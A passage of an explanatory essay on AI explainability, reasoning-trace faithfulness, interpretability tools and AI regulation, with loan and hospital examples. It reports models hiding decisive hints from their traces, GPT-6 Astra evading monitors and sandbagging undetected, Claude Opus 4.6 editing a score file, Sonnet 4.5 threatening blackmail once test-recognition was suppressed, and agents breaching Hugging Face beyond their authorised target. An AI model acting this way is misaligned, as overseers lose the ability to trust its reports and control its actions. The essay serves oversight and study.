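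The same thing could easily happen in a hospital. If a patient's record includes the note "consultant suspects pneumonia", a model might diagnose pneumonia because of the note but write a trace that discusses only the X-ray, and the doctor would mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference.

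Traces acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. A bank that includes last year's refusal with a new application therefore shouldn't count on the trace to reveal that the old decision influenced the new one.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new test and 39% in the old one, but this is not evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young thinks the difference is probably due to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The exact percentages are a poor guide to any particular product, but omissions were common by either method.

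People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who see the reasoning trace. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword search is crude, since a trace can mention a hint without relying on it, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

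*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, so any written account of them has to leave some out. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

They tested three small models with other measures. For one measure, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the trace had contributed to the answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful traces in many tests, and for 60% in one. They also had each model answer the same question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in data labels or marked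 by black squares, extra attempts made almost no difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not prove a trace is false, but an omission can still harm the refused applicant. She receives one letter, which would normally rest on one trace, and if the letter leaves out the factor that decided her case, she can't contest that factor. The EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and an incomplete trace could fail that test as badly as an invented one.

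An incomplete trace can be more useful for monitoring, where a reader only needs enough evidence to raise an alarm. This usefulness, which researchers call monitorability, depends on the behaviour the reader wants to detect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a 2026 benchmark, MonitorBench, in which monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the intermediate steps. A model that needs to work through a harmful plan in writing is therefore easier to catch than one that favours a certain kind of applicant.

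### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical report as describing "a substantial decrease".

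OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide its behaviour. It found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

The last figure is encouraging, but flags can fall either because a model misbehaves less or because less of its misbehaviour is detected. If the flags came partly from reading reasoning traces, less revealing traces would also have lowered the count. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

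### Tracing an answer inside the model

One such way is to study the model's internal calculations. It is hard because a single unit of a language model usually does several unrelated jobs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to get round this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the network. Its 30 million units, called features, often correspond to a concept that a person can recognise, such as Texas.
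2. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word. They drew the result as a network of arrows, called an attribution graph, and removed the weak links.
3. They grouped related features by hand.
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

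For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. The intervention is also essential because the graph describes the substitute model and may be wrong about the original.

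The method can also expose false explanations. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, as taught in schools. But according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it had combined two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. In a harder problem, its explanation included a cosine calculation, but the researchers found no trace of the model having done it.

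However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful explanations captured only a small part of what the model did. In March 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, explaining 40 refused loans would take a specialist three working weeks, and a loan file is far longer than those prompts. AI assistance may have shortened the work since then, but a bank still couldn't use this method for routine refusal letters.

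### Words the model does not write

In July 2026, Anthropic published a faster way to read some of a model's internal state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists words the model is disposed to write at some point, whether or not it writes them.

A language model processes text in a series of stages, or layers. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the model's internal state, h, would alter its final state at the same and later positions in the text. They averaged this over a thousand sample texts:

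J = average of (change in final h ÷ change in h at this layer)

The method multiplies the current state by J and then applies the model's usual last step for turning states into words, which gives a ranked list. The average separates a general readiness to mention a concept from the effect of one particular text.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the list for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

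A larger experiment tested whether these patterns were special. The researchers split each concept's internal representation into a part readable with the lens, typically 6–7% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping one concept's readable part for another's moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

The readable patterns accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model could barely reason in several steps, but it still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Sorting loan applications into good and bad risks may be more like those tasks than like the riddle about the spider, in which case the lens would reveal little about the decision a bank most needs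 to explain.

The lens looks more promising for monitoring. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. While it wrote the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model processed the scenario. When researchers switched off the corresponding patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test, which should worry anyone who relies on tests before release.

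The company that makes the models conducted both studies, but it has released code for the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Both methods require access to a model's internal state, so an outsider who can reach the model only over the internet can't apply them.

### What developers must disclose and report

Lawmakers have concentrated on disclosure and incidents, and have mostly left these explanation methods unregulated. In the EU, duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model. According to Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the few providers with the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

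A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to do this. The European Commission explains that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, while its transparency chapter is open to all providers. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes, but the duties behind it are mandatory. Signing gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

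Before releasing a model, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on its risks and how they have reduced them, according to the law firm BCLP. They must also track serious incidents throughout the model's life and take corrective action, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission issued a template for their incident reports in November 2025 (MLex, 2025).

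Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, in force since January 2026, made much of what companies had promised in Seoul a legal duty. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report certain incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York's law applies from January 2027, and Illinois has also legislated on frontier models.

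| Law | Main disclosure | Deadline for reporting incidents | Must the developer explain an output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Model report to the AI Office; documentation for companies that build on the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California | Public safety framework; public report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
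| New York | Public safety framework | 72 hours | No |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an explanation of a model's behaviour. It mentions transparency into a model's reasoning as a possible safety measure, and provides for outside evaluators to see reasoning traces where they exist. The evaluators may then learn why a model gave dangerous advice in a test. This does not help a patient or borrower, and a developer can comply without being able to explain any particular answer. Researchers can trace so little of a model's behaviour that developers could not currently meet a general duty to explain it.

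### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

Incident reports depend on the developer noticing the incident. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are programs in which a model takes actions, such as running software, without a person approving each step. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible.

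OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced strict controls on training and evaluations to address weaknesses the incident had exposed. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of Astra in which the model can use tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. The company has added similar monitoring for customers' use of Astra with tools. It also tests models for misbehaviour before staff may use them, and it paused work that did not meet the new rules.

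OpenAI also drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The company has since added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

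### When a bank cannot get the information it owes

OpenAI's monitoring looks for misbehaving models and dangerous uses. It won't tell a bank that its loan scores have become less accurate.

Suppose a bank uses a language model over the internet to read applications and give each one a risk score. As both provider and deployer of a high-risk system, the bank will have to meet the AI Act's documentation and monitoring duties from December 2027. It may already have to give refused applicants an explanation under the GDPR.

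Article 53 of the AI Act requires the supplier to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties, while allowing it to protect its trade secrets. Under the code's transparency chapter, the supplier fills in a standard form and normally answers further requests within 14 days. This is transparency in the narrow sense, because the bank can learn what the model is for and what kind of data the supplier trained it on, but the form contains nothing about a particular applicant.

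For that, the bank might turn to the reasoning trace, but suppliers differ in what they provide. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can return the full trace, while OpenAI provides only a summary. Google displays the model's thinking in its own online tool but sends a customer's software only a signed code in its place. So a bank that uses OpenAI's model would explain its decision from a summary of a trace that may itself have left out the decisive factor.

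OpenAI has a serious argument for withholding the full text of its models' reasoning traces. If customers read them, the company would come under pressure to train its models to write more presentable traces, which would be less useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2024 that it was protecting a competitive advantage. Withholding the full text may help a developer monitor its model while denying a bank the best available account of a decision.

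The bank probably can't pass its duty to the supplier. Unlike the credit agency in the SCHUFA case, a model supplier does not set out to score anyone. The bank chose the task, wrote the instructions and decided what to do with the answer, so a court would probably hold it responsible even though nobody at the bank can see the calculation.

When the high-risk rules apply, Article 25 will require the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A large bank may be able to negotiate the terms, but a district hospital will more likely have to accept the supplier's standard ones. The article also can't oblige a supplier to provide an explanation it doesn't have.

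Monitoring is also harder because the supplier can change the model. A hospital that tested a diagnostic tool in March may be using a different model by June, with different errors, even though its patients and its own software have not changed. Two precautions require no access to the model's internals. The hospital should insist on a fixed version and on notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also keep a few hundred past cases with confirmed diagnoses and test each new version on them before doctors use it.

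A bank can avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract two figures, income and missed payments, from payslips and account statements. The simple loan formula can then calculate the score. Suppose the model misreads an income of €50,000 as €40,000, and the applicant has missed one payment. She scores 2.5 instead of 3, and the bank refuses her. Its letter can show the whole calculation, including the wrong income, and she will spot the mistake at once, even if nobody knows why the model misread the payslip.

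This doesn't work where the model's judgement is the reason for using it, as when a hospital wants a diagnosis from a patient's entire record. Doctors can still compare the diagnosis with the scan and the blood tests, and the hospital can measure how often the tool is right for its own patients. If the hospital can't measure that, or if the law requires an explanation that neither it nor its supplier can give, it should not use the tool for that decision. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the same position on lenders whose models are too complex to explain, and who owns the model makes no difference to the patient or the borrower.
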